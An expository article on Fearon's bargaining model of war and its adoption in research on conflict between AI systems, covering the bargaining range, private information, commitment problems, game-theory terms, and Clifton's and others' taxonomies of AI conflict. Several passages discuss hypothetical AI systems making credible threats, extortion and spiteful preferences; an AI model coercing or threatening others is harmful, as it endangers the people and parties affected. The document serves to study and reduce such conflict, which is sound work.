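# Fearon's bargaining model of war in research on conflict between AI systems

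## Why war between rational states is a puzzle

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science that treats war as a failure to strike a deal. Two states want the same thing, either could fight for it, and fighting would harm them both. The puzzle is why they don't settle beforehand on terms that both prefer to war. The standard version of the model comes from the American political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist explanations for war*. From 2019 onward, researchers who study how advanced AI systems might come into conflict adopted Fearon's question and his short list of possible answers.

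Scholars give three kinds of explanation for why wars recur even though they are costly. The first is that leaders are irrational, and neglect the costs of war or misjudge the consequences of their actions. The second is that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. The third is that even leaders who weigh every risk and cost may end up fighting. Fearon examines only the third kind, which mattered to neorealism, the dominant school in international relations when he wrote in 1995. Neorealism attributes war to the system of states rather than to human nature or the defects of particular governments, so it needs to explain why rational states would fight.

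There is also a methodological reason to start with rational actors, given in Slantchev's undergraduate lecture *Causes of War* (2005). If anyone can avoid a ruinous fight, it should be people who analyze their situation correctly and keep their tempers. If something causes war even among them, goodwill and better understanding will not remove it. Real actors also get angry and make mistakes, but this only makes war easier to explain.

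### Inefficiency before and after the war

Historians often distinguish wars that leaders wanted from wars they stumbled into. Fearon thinks this distinction comes from confusing two moments at which one can ask whether a war was wasteful. On the historians' view, a wanted war is sad but, unlike an unwanted one, not puzzling, because both governments considered the alternatives and found no settlement that suited them both better than fighting.

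Suppose two states fight a war that ends with a province split 70 to 30. Both would have been better off agreeing to that split beforehand, because they would have avoided the deaths and expense of fighting. The war was therefore inefficient *ex post*, meaning that once it is over, every party would have preferred some other feasible outcome. This is true however small the losses were, and even for a victor whose gains far exceeded its losses, since it could have had the same gains without fighting. The only exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

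Before the war, or *ex ante*, nobody knows that the split will be 70 to 30, so a government can only compare a treaty with a gamble at particular odds. The conventional account of wanted wars amounts to the claim that two rational governments can both prefer this gamble to every treaty they might sign. Fearon built his model to find out when that is possible.

### The model

The model represents the disputed issue as a line from 0 to 1, on which each point x is a possible settlement. For example, x could be the share of a territory that state A controls. A wants x to be close to 1, and state B, which gets the remaining 1 − x, wants it to be close to 0. In the simplest case, each state values a settlement at the share it receives.

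If the two fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero, whoever wins. The value that each side can expect from war is then:

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

War in this model is a costly lottery in which the winner takes the whole stake and both states bear the costs of fighting. State A's cost, cA, is measured relative to the value of the stake, so it is high when A has little to gain from winning, even if A expects hardly any damage.

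A prefers a settlement to war when its share x is larger than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. Both conditions hold for every x between p − cA and p + cB. This interval, (p − cA, p + cB), is the bargaining range: the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. (Where the formula runs below 0 or above 1, the range stops at the end of the line.)

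Before any such cut at the ends, the width of the range is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war. Since both costs are positive, the range is never empty. The odds of victory determine where the range lies but don't affect its width. A stronger A can therefore demand a larger share, but an unequal balance of power is not in itself a reason to fight, because the treaty can reflect it.

Fearon's proof also covers states that dislike risk. On a scale where no territory is worth 0 and all of it is worth 1, such a state values a share x at some amount u(x) that is at least x. For example, it values half the territory for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If ε is smaller than both cA and cB, then A values any settlement within ε of p at no less than p − ε, which is more than the p − cA it expects from war. B values its share at no less than 1 − p − ε, which is more than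 the 1 − p − cB it expects from war, so both prefer the settlement.

### Two worked examples

Fearon illustrates the result with two players who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Neither will accept less than $30, but every division in whole dollars from ($31, $69) to ($69, $31) leaves both better off than fighting. In the model's notation, p is 0.5, each cost is 0.2, and the bargaining range is (0.3, 0.7). Together the players can expect $60 from a war over $100, and the $40 they lose by fighting equals the width of the bargaining range.

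Both states can still do better by bargaining when their chances of winning are unequal and war is more profitable than in this example. Slantchev works through such a case. A and B dispute a territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 percent chance of winning and would spend $2 billion on the war; B has a 35 percent chance and would spend $1 billion. A can expect 6.5 − 2 = $4.5 billion from fighting and B can expect 3.5 − 1 = $2.5 billion, so war is profitable for both. Each would accept a settlement worth at least what it expects from war, and these minimums add up to $7 billion, leaving $3 billion to share. If they share it equally, A takes land worth $6 billion and B takes land worth $4 billion. A gets more because it would probably win a war, so the possibility of force shapes the settlement even though neither state uses it.

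### What the result rests on

The argument depends on three substantive assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially strong. One is that both states know there is a single true probability that A would win, even if they don't know what it is. Their estimates may differ, and if both are optimistic, they may see no deal worth taking. But rational states should still understand that their estimates cannot both be right, and that whatever the true probability is, some settlement would be better for both than war.

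The states must also have no taste for risk. Fearon loosely describes this as leaders preferring a half share to an even chance of everything or nothing. Suppose instead that both players in the $100 game love gambling and value a share x at x², so that half the money is worth a quarter of the whole. With even odds and a cost of war of 0.2 on this new scale, war is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each player, but a settlement is better than war only if x² exceeds 0.3, which takes a share of about 55 percent. The players cannot both have 55 percent, so there is no bargaining range and they fight. Fearon defends the assumption on empirical grounds. A leader who loved risk this much would be like a compulsive gambler, accepting a series of bets that can be expected to end in the loss of the state and the regime. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, and mentions Hitler as a possible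 exception.

Finally, the issue must be divisible, so that for every point on the line there is a treaty the states could sign. If only a few settlements are possible, all of them may fall outside the range.

All three rely on Fearon's treatment of each state as one rational actor with one set of preferences, the "billiard ball" of neorealist theory. This excludes the case in which a leader benefits from a war that harms the population. Fearon says that such causes are very important in practice, but he leaves them out because he wants to know what can go wrong without them. He responds similarly to the complaint that real leaders are often irrational, arguing that one cannot tell how much irrationality contributes to war until one knows what rational states would have done. Whether an AI system counts as one actor is a separate question.

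### Why anarchy and expected gains are not answers

The most familiar explanation of war in international relations is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to police their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy makes international politics different from politics inside a well-ordered state. But the lack of a higher authority explains only why states are free to use force. If fighting brings losses however the war turns out, one still has to explain why states would fight when an agreement could avoid those losses. Waltz's sentence gives no reason why they could not reach one.

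The same gap appears in arguments from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can leave its neighbor less secure. Suppose a nervous state builds up its arms and frightens another into attacking. If the first state foresaw the attack and armed anyway, the argument assumes a deadlock, with no deal that both sides prefer to war, but in Fearon's model such deals exist under very broad conditions. If the first state did not foresee the attack, it miscalculated, and one still needs to know why the two governments could not have cleared this up by talking. Fearon brings anarchy back into his account later, but only where he can point to a particular agreement that fails because nobody can enforce it.

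A second common explanation is that states fight when they expect to gain by it. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita gave this idea an influential formal version, arguing that war can be rational when both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. But an expected gain isn't enough to make war rational, because a state has to compare war with the best settlement the other side would accept. In Slantchev's territory example, both states expect to gain billions from war, yet both would be foolish to fight because a settlement could give each of them more.

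### Some terms from game theory

Even when a bargaining range exists, two states that each choose for themselves may not end up inside it. The literature on conflict routinely describes this problem in the terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. If everyone on a road drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left alone. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

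In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is worse for both players than keeping silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a version in which the police hold two robbers and offer each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves two for stealing the getaway car. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of two. Letting them talk first would not help, because neither could hold the other to a promise to keep silent, and each would still serve less time by confessing.

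In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Each driver's best result is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. If neither driver randomizes, there are two equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so the drivers disagree about which equilibrium is better.

In the Stag Hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by hunting together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) assigns each hunter 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare, though both hunters prefer the stag. They face an assurance problem, because a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will hunt hare instead. Fearon thinks this is a poor model of how wars begin.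 If each of two states would attack only because it expected the other to, they should be able to resolve the problem by communicating.

The three games differ only in how each player ranks four possible results. In the table, "cooperate" means staying silent, swerving or hunting the stag, and "defect" means the opposite.

| Game | A player's ranking, best result first | Equilibria without randomizing |
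|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I alone defect; both cooperate; both defect; I alone cooperate | Both defect |
| Chicken | I alone defect; both cooperate; I alone cooperate; both defect | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate; I defect, whatever the other does; I alone cooperate | Both cooperate, or both defect |

When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter (Osborne 2004), describes a challenger deciding whether to enter a market and an incumbent who can fight or acquiesce if it does. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If they fight, both get 0. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, because a challenger who expects a fight does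 best to stay out, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight if no one enters. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would prefer to acquiesce and get 1 rather than fight and get 0. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which a fresh game could begin, including points the players never reach. One usually finds a subgame perfect equilibrium by working backward from the last move. In this example, the incumbent would acquiesce, so the challenger enters.

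In Fearon's model, the same reasoning leads to peace when neither side has private information. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. In the $100 game, B will accept any division that leaves it at least the $30 it could expect from fighting. A knows this, so it demands $70, and B accepts without a war, though it gets no more than it could expect from fighting.

### The candidate causes

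Fearon identifies three reasons rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their own strength or willingness to fight and a reason to misrepresent it, so they cannot find out which settlements the other side would accept. They may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer some settlement to war but one of them would later have reason to break it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, so that no settlement the states could sign lies within the bargaining range. Fearon grants that indivisibility is a logically sound explanation but finds it less convincing than the others, since states can usually add payments or link one issue to another. He concludes that there are essentially two ways for rational, unitary states to end up at war.

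States always have secrets, and there is never a world government to enforce their treaties, yet most disputes end without a war. Fearon concedes that conditions which are always present cannot explain why one dispute turns violent and another does not. He says that explaining this requires more specific models, in which quantities such as the size of a shift in power can vary from case to case. Erik Gartzke went further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any account that did make them sufficient would leave the outbreak of war partly to chance. Such an account could not fully explain why a particular war began.

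## How the model entered AI conflict research and what it replaced

Before 2019, writing about conflict between advanced AI systems appeared largely on online forums, and much of it concerned threats. Writers asked how a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should respond to blackmail. They also asked whether an agent gains from precommitment, which means binding itself in advance to a course of action that it would later prefer to abandon.

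Stuart Armstrong's post *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), on the forum LessWrong, is typical. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she gives him money. The scandal would ruin him as well, so she might think he is bluffing. But if he can credibly commit to carrying out the threat, she will pay and the affair will stay secret. Likewise, if the countess could bind herself never to pay a blackmailer, and he knew it, he would gain nothing by threatening her.

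Other posts proposed defenses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, suggested how an agent could bargain with others whose standards of fairness differ from its own, without rewarding those who demand too much. Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017 and 2018 that an AI could adopt a "surrogate goal", something it does not really value, so that extortionists would threaten that instead of what it cares about. All these posts were about the best policy for one agent, and whether the two parties had wasted anything between them was a secondary question. The best policy often depended on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, because a blackmailer who can predict a refusal has no reason to make the threat.

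### The threat game

The simplest model of a threat has three moves. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) presents both this model and Fearon's explanations of war.

Suppose that the two meet only once and that carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. The threat is then empty, like the incumbent's threat to fight in the market-entry game. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the threatener would back down after a refusal, so the target refuses and nobody carries out a threat.

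Clifton doubts that this result will hold in practice. A threatener that expects to make more threats later may punish a refusal to build a reputation. People also punish when they have nothing to gain. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat. AI systems might do the same if humans take part in their decisions, or if training alongside other agents gives them humanlike habits. The threatener may also commit itself beforehand by removing the option of backing down or making that option worse for itself, as the baron does.

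If the threatener can commit to carrying out its threat and the target knows this, the target gives in. If the threatener cannot commit, the target refuses and the threatener backs down. In both cases, the threatener never carries out the threat, so long as both sides understand the game and each other. The three-move game therefore does not explain why two agents who can both foresee the damage sometimes fail to avoid it, which is much the same puzzle that war poses.

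### States competing over AI

Scholars of international politics had already begun to apply ideas about war to AI, with states as the players. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, warned that advanced AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war by shifting the balance of power or by giving a large advantage to whoever strikes first. He also asked whether AI could help states overcome "commitment problems". Great powers have no strong legal system above them, but they might be able to write binding penalties into contracts that an AI adjudicates. Cheap surveillance might let them check that others are keeping an agreement, while cryptography protects their remaining secrets. These are recognizably Fearon's concerns, but Dafoe raises them separately and does not list Fearon's three causes of war.

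This is still a separate use of the bargaining approach, in which governments bargain and AI is a technology that changes their odds of victory or their costs of fighting. The approach needs little adjustment here because Fearon had states in mind. The main question is how far AI could upset a deal. Dafoe expects agreements on AI to be likelier when states can verify compliance quickly and when a state that cheats would need a long time to gain a dangerous lead. He thinks AI compares badly with other technologies on both counts, though technical research might help. The researchers who took up Fearon's list from 2019 onward instead put AI systems in the place of the states, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein later put humanity on one side and AI systems on the other.

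### The 2020 research agenda

Jesse Clifton wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. The agenda first appeared as a series of forum posts in December 2019, and the Center published it as a single document in January 2020. It covers "cooperation failures", including destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, between parties that have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more powerful.

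The agenda starts with social dilemmas, a family of games in which Clifton includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In these games both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but greed or fear can lead them to defect anyway. Greed is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other player cooperates, and fear is what a player gains by doing so when the other player defects. With Clifton's payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both motives, Chicken only greed and the Stag Hunt only fear.

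Clifton considers such games too simple for many conflicts. States on the brink of war have private information, negotiate over long periods and monitor each other, and a table with four outcomes cannot represent any of this. Clifton therefore turned to the literature on bargaining and war, and took from Fearon the three explanations, under the names "credibility", "incomplete information" and "indivisible stakes". Clifton then sets aside indivisible stakes, arguing, after the political scientist Robert Powell, that two sides who cannot divide a prize would both do better to hold a lottery for it, weighted by their chances of winning a war, than to fight. The next parts of the agenda cover the other two causes. One deals with credibility, and in another Clifton looks for "peaceful bargaining strategies", which avoid conflict and which rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to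 it.

Private information and weak commitments were useful concepts for research on AI conflict because AI might change both. An AI that can rewrite its own code or build a successor may be able to bind itself in ways that no government can, and one that can examine a rival's code may learn things that no spy could discover. Clifton draws here on program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If private information and weak commitments cause wars between states, researchers can ask whether any planned AI system would make these problems better or worse.

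Clifton is not confident that AI systems would bargain peacefully by default. Human overseers may dictate how their systems bargain, and people are not systematically rational bargainers. Training that resembles evolution could give AI systems similar habits. Even fully rational agents could fail to cooperate if there are several ways to do so and they choose different ones. The agenda also does not assume that the parties are superintelligent. People assisted by narrow but powerful AI tools could suffer the same failures. This differs considerably from the forum posts, which assumed a single ideal reasoner.

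### Cooperative AI

At about the same time, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) also drew on Fearon's model. The paper called for AI researchers to treat cooperation as a field of study in its own right. Seven of its eight authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the eighth, Dafoe, had written the governance agenda. Their first draft dates from August 2019, some months before Clifton's agenda appeared, so they may well have adopted Fearon's model independently.

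Dafoe and colleagues were interested in much more than war, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to pandemic preparation. They organize the field around four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Fearon's argument helps them explain why commitment needs separate attention. Better understanding and communication can fix failures caused by a lack of information, but players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect even with full information. Dafoe and colleagues cite Fearon and Powell for the view that when rational agents fail to cooperate, there must be either an information problem or a commitment problem. They mention indivisible stakes only in a footnote.

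One of their examples is a driver waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would let the others pass, but one of them might take the space, and none can credibly promise not to. Everyone waits, although all would prefer that the cars behind drive on and leave the space alone. This has the structure of Fearon's commitment problem without the violence.

Fearon's list of causes is less complete when extended from war to cooperation in general, because it leaves out failures of coordination. Fearon thought that two states that only needed to coordinate could do so by talking. Drivers, companies and software agents often have no chance to talk, or can choose among many acceptable arrangements. Dafoe and colleagues discuss coordination under the heading of institutions and conventions, but do not connect it to Fearon's list.

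They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Fearon himself spoke at the workshop on December 12, according to the program in NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020). His talk, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, distinguished the problem of reaching a good outcome under given rules from the problem of designing better rules, and was not about the bargaining model. He thought it fairly clear how AI could help with the first problem but less clear how it could help with the second, and asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". The first problem is mostly one of choosing among several equilibria, which his 1995 paper had largely passed over.

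### The 2022 taxonomy

The closest adaptation of Fearon's 1995 argument came two years later, in Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Clifton poses Fearon's puzzle with artificial general intelligences (AGIs) in place of states. AGIs are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is inefficient when judged after the event.

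Clifton wanted to test the idea that sufficiently capable AIs would avoid fighting. If Fearon is right that even actors who make no mistakes can end up at war, greater intelligence does not guarantee peace. It would have to give AIs an ability that states lack, such as proving what they know or binding themselves to a treaty. Clifton thinks AGIs might well be better at both. But early systems could become able to start a destructive conflict before they have these abilities, and some facts about a complex civilization may be too hard for anyone to verify.

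The list of causes also changed. Private information and the inability to commit remain, but miscoordination replaces indivisible stakes in the main list. Clifton explains that Fearon assumes states will find an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximizes its own expected utility, meaning that it chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best. Two agents can both do this and still make incompatible demands. Separately, Clifton considers agents whose preferences make them less averse to conflict, such as spiteful agents that value harm to others. Clifton believes the full list covers all but a few implausible cases, and draws it as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes.

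Having separated the causes, Clifton could propose something to do about each one:

| Cause of conflict | What AI developers could do about it |
|---|---|
| Private information | Build AIs that are better able to disclose what they know and prove it |
| Inability to commit | Build AIs that are better able to make credible commitments |
| Miscoordination | Instruct overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in their AIs |
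| Conflict-prone preferences | Find and remove training environments that reward spite, and test systems for it |

The remedies are harder to separate than the causes. An AI that can make firmer commitments may find it easier to keep a treaty, but it can also commit to a demand that conflicts with another party's. Perfect disclosure and commitment might remove the first two causes, but small improvements might make them worse, for example by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often. Clifton reports that unpublished modeling at the Center supports this last worry. Dafoe and colleagues had noted in 2020 that information and commitment problems are often intertwined in practice and that solving one can substitute for solving the other.

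### From three causes to seven risk factors

By 2025 Fearon's causes were part of a much longer list. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, surveys what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. Its more than forty authors include Clifton and three people who also wrote the 2020 paper on cooperative AI. The report distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. It then describes seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

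Private information appears among the seven as "information asymmetries", and the commitment problem as "commitment and trust". The other five have little to do with Fearon. They include errors that spread through networks, feedback between systems that adapt to one another, and security weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues cite Fearon on both of his main causes and, like Clifton, use Fearon's argument to warn against complacency. More capable AI may not solve the problem when bargaining fails because each side has a strategic reason to hide something. They compare this to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

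The scheme's place in the Center's own work is less certain. The Center now describes the agenda as a January 2020 publication and refers readers to a separate overview for its current priorities. In 2022, Clifton already mentioned colleagues who were studying how evolution produces spite and whether AI training could do the same. That research concerns what agents want, which Fearon's explanations take as given.

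### What the change accomplished

The forum posts were about how an agent can win or resist a contest of threats, whereas Fearon wanted to explain why all the parties end up worse off than they needed to be. Advice on winning helps one side only while the other side lacks it. If both the baron and the countess learn to commit themselves first, they may end up with the scandal that neither wants. But both sides have a reason to adopt a way of avoiding an inefficient outcome, so researchers can publish one without first deciding whose side they are on.

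Researchers could also study the new question without settling as many philosophical ones. Forum writers had argued at length over which decision theory an ideal agent would follow. The 2022 taxonomy covers this debate in a footnote, where Clifton says the choice of theory should not qualitatively change the list of causes, though agents following some theories may avoid conflict more often. For example, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where others would defect.

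The 2020 agenda still includes the threat game, a section on surrogate goals and another on the foundations of decision theory, so "replaced" is too strong a word for what happened to the older material. Clifton added a reason to study these topics together. A threat that the threatener carries out is now one of several kinds of inefficient outcome, and researchers can check whether it has the same causes as war.

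### Extortion

Extortion shows how far this approach can go. Clifton gives a numerical example in which a threatener decides whether to commit itself to a threat and a target decides whether to give in:

| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | Target −5, threatener +5 | Both 0 |
| Target refuses | Target −10, threatener −2 | Both 0 |

If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, they lose 12 between them. Both would have been better off if the threatener had made no threat or if the target had given in. Clifton therefore thinks that carrying out a threat seems inefficient in the same way as war. The threatener has to spend resources to cause the harm, and may face retaliation or legal action.

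Fearon's model describes this case well. Suppose the two could agree on any payment from the target to the threatener. The target would rather pay anything less than 10 than suffer the threat. The threatener would rather accept any payment than carry out the threat, and would itself pay up to 2 to avoid doing so. The bargaining range runs from −2 to 10, and its width of 12 is again the combined cost of conflict. Private information can also explain why the two fail to agree on a payment in this range. With these numbers, the threat is worth making if the threatener believes the target has more than a 2 in 7 chance of giving in, or about 29 percent. A threatener that is unsure how stubborn its target is may reasonably make the threat, only for the target to refuse.

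When the threat succeeds, the target loses 5, the threatener gains 5, and nothing is destroyed. No other outcome in the table would be better for both, because the threatener prefers this one to all the others. A successful threat is therefore efficient in Fearon's sense, however terrible it is for the target, so a taxonomy of inefficient outcomes leaves it out. Likewise, in Fearon's model of war, a state that surrenders most of its territory to avoid an invasion has reached a peaceful and therefore efficient settlement.

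Pointing out that threats usually cost something to make hardly meets this objection. If the threat cost 1 in this example, the threatener would end up with only 4, and both sides would prefer a payment of 4.5 with no threat. Successful extortion would then be inefficient too, but the improvement would consist of the victim paying slightly less. There may be larger losses elsewhere, and Clifton suggests studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to find out what threats cost the people who make them and how much they harm third parties.

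Hammond and colleagues have the same difficulty. They define conflict as any outcome between agents with partly differing interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. They then list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, although a threat that succeeds in the way the table shows does not meet the definition. Clifton concedes in the 2022 taxonomy that defining conflict as inefficiency is arguably a limitation, because the definition does not distinguish the worst conflicts from cases in which agents bargain inefficiently but avoid catastrophe.

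In Fearon's account, states may fight because they cannot commit to a settlement, but extortion succeeds because the extortionist can commit to punishing a refusal. A technology that makes AI systems' promises credible could therefore make their threats credible too. Clifton points out that the law usually helps people commit to promises but not to threats. People can sign enforceable contracts, but a threatener cannot publicly ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. Dafoe and colleagues wonder whether developers could preserve this distinction by favoring commitments that need the consent of everyone involved. A victim would have little reason to consent to a commitment made only to threaten them.

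Clifton warns that this kind of research could do harm. A better understanding of commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Naively applying idealized models of rationality might also be worse than not using them. Critics have said this of some formal work on Cold War strategy, and Clifton cites Fred Kaplan's history of the American nuclear strategists. For example, someone who took the table literally might advise the target to pay whenever it faces a committed threat, since it loses 5 by paying and 10 by refusing. But once others knew that the target followed this advice, each could gain 5 by threatening it.

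## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Historians often explain a war by saying that one side misjudged how willing the other was to fight, as Germany misjudged Russia and Britain in 1914 and North Korea misjudged the United States in 1950. Fearon thinks these explanations are incomplete because they don't explain what stopped the governments from telling each other what they would fight for. Each government had a reason to share this information, since doing so would have shown them settlements that both preferred to war.

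The same gap appears when the two sides disagree about who is stronger, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey considered the usual cause of war. In the $100 game, if each player is certain it will win, each expects to gain $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. But a rational player who sees that its opponent is equally confident should suspect that the opponent knows something it does not. If they shared what they knew, they would reach the same estimate of their relative strength and could settle.

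Fearon argues that although each side wants to avoid war, its desire for a good deal gives it a reason to hide or distort what it knows.

### A safe demand and a risky one

Suppose A and B agree that A would win a war with probability 0.5, and that fighting would cost A 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 (a "resolute" B) or 0.35 (a "reluctant" B), and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

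B accepts any demand up to 0.5 plus its own cost, which is 0.55 for a resolute B and 0.85 for a reluctant one. (Assume that B accepts when it is indifferent.) A therefore has two demands worth considering:

| A's demand | If B is resolute | If B is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 | B accepts, A gets 0.55 |
| 0.85 | B fights, A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 |

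Let q be the probability that B is reluctant. The larger demand is worth 0.85q + 0.4(1 − q) to A, which is more than 0.55 whenever q is greater than 1/3. If A thinks the two kinds of B are equally likely, the larger demand is worth 0.625, so A accepts an even chance of war.

A faces a risk-return trade-off. A larger demand gets A more if B accepts, but makes B more likely to fight. A rationally takes this risk, even though it knows that a settlement at 0.5 would be better than war for both sides, whichever kind of B it faces, because a safe demand would give up too much if B is reluctant. Fearon proves a more general version in which B's cost can take any value in a continuous range. If A's own cost is small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

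### Why B cannot simply tell A

Now suppose B can announce its cost of war before A makes its demand. If A believed every claim to be resolute, it would demand only 0.55 from any B that made one. A reluctant B would then make the same claim to keep 0.45 instead of 0.15. Since both kinds of B would say the same thing, A learns nothing and still demands 0.85. Game theorists call such costless announcements cheap talk. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining they change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demand at random.

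Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it was backing Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when it had become hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

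Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the private information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its war plan to prove its strength, the plan might no longer have worked. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

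### Signals that cost something

A signal is informative only if a state reluctant to fight would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would hurt a leader politically at home if broken.

A variant of the example shows why a signal's cost alone may not make it credible. Suppose that once A thinks it knows B's cost of war, the two settle in the middle of the bargaining range. The range runs from 0.4 to 0.55 with a resolute B and from 0.4 to 0.85 with a reluctant one, so B keeps 0.525 if A thinks it is resolute and 0.375 if A thinks it is reluctant. A reluctant B would give up as much as 0.15 to pass as resolute. A resolute B would give up only 0.075 to prove itself, because it can always fight a war that is worth 0.45 to it. Any signal costly enough to deter a reluctant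 B would therefore also deter a resolute one.

A risk of war can distinguish a resolute B from a reluctant one, because a reluctant B has more to lose from war. Suppose that mobilizing troops leads to war 40 percent of the time, whatever either side wants. A reluctant B that mobilizes can expect 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.375, which is no more than it would get by being honest. A resolute B can expect 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.495, which is better than the 0.45 it could get by fighting. Mobilizing can therefore convince A that B is resolute, but it makes war more likely if A would otherwise have made the safe demand. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war and may increase it.

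War can itself be a signal. A small state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show that it is hard to subdue, and a rising state may fight to show that it is stronger than others realize.

### What any bargaining procedure could achieve

In the original example, an arbitrator could have prevented the war by proposing a settlement at 0.5. The war depended both on what A did not know and on bargaining rules that let A gamble on getting more. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked what any bargaining procedure could achieve, including mediation and long negotiations, as long as each side remains free to reject a settlement and fight. They used a theorem called the revelation principle. Under this theorem, any bargaining procedure can be replaced by a simpler one with the same results, in which each side reports its private information and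 does best by reporting it truthfully. If no truthful procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

Fey and Ramsay found that when the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, some procedure can always guarantee peace. For example, an arbitrator can divide the stake according to the odds of victory. But any procedure that guarantees peace must give a resolute state the same share, on average, as a reluctant one, because otherwise the reluctant state would imitate the resolute one. A state can therefore profit from its resolve only if there is some risk of war.

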